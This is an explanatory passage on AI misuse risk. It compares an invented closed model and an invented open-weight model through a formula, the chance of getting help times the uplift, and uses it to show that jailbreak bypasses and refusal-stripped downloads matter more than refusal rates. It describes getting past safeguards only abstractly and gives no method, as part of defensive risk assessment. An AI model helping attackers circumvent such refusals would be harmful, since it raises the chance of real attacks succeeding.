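### Two models compared

A much simpler calculation is often enough to show which evidence matters. For one type of actor, the chance of success that a model adds to each attempt is

**g × u**

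or the chance of getting help times the unrestricted uplift. Take two invented models. Model A is a powerful closed model that refuses 99% of hazardous requests. Unrestricted, it would raise an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Model B is a weaker open-weight model that refuses 65% and would raise the chance by 0.1 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99% | 65% |
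| u | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Added success if g equals the answer rate | 0.02 points | 0.035 points |
| g when attackers can bypass the refusals | 0.5 | 1 |
| Added success with the bypass | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| g if A's safeguards hold | 0.02 | 1 |
| Added success if A's safeguards hold | 0.04 points | 0.1 points |

Suppose a known bypass gives half of the attackers who use A the help they need, while anyone can download a copy of B with its refusals removed. A then adds 1 point per attempt, ten times as much as B, although someone who treated the answer rate as g would conclude that A is safer. If A's developer has strong filters, bans accounts and repairs jailbreaks quickly enough to hold g to 0.02, A adds only 0.04 points and is safer than B. A's refusal rate on direct questions could be 99% in both cases.

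The two models are equally dangerous per attempt when A's g is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. A's developer should therefore focus on finding out whether g is above or below 0.05, by attacking the safeguards and timing how long repairs take. Raising the refusal rate on direct questions from 99% to 99.9% would hardly matter if the bypass still worked. For B, the priority is to measure u after retraining the model to be as helpful as possible. If u turned out to be 1 point instead of 0.1, B would add 1 point per attempt, and better refusals would not reduce that.

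A's g may also differ between attackers. If 95% of attempts come from people who can't find a bypass (g = 0.02) and 5% from people who can (g = 0.5), the average is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044. A then adds about 0.09 points per attempt, slightly less than B. If a skilled attacker publishes a bypass, the average could rise to 0.5 within days.

B resembles Beam in its refusal rate and open weights, but nobody has measured Beam's uplift, so the 0.1 is not an estimate of Beam's uplift. The comparison also leaves out how many people would use each model and how much harm they would do, so a widely used closed model with a low g × u could still add more total risk than a little-used open one.

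A's developer can also correct a mistake by adding filters or withdrawing the model, which B's developer can't do once people have downloaded copies. B therefore needs stronger evidence that u is low, and that evidence has to allow for better tools and training methods that appear after the release.
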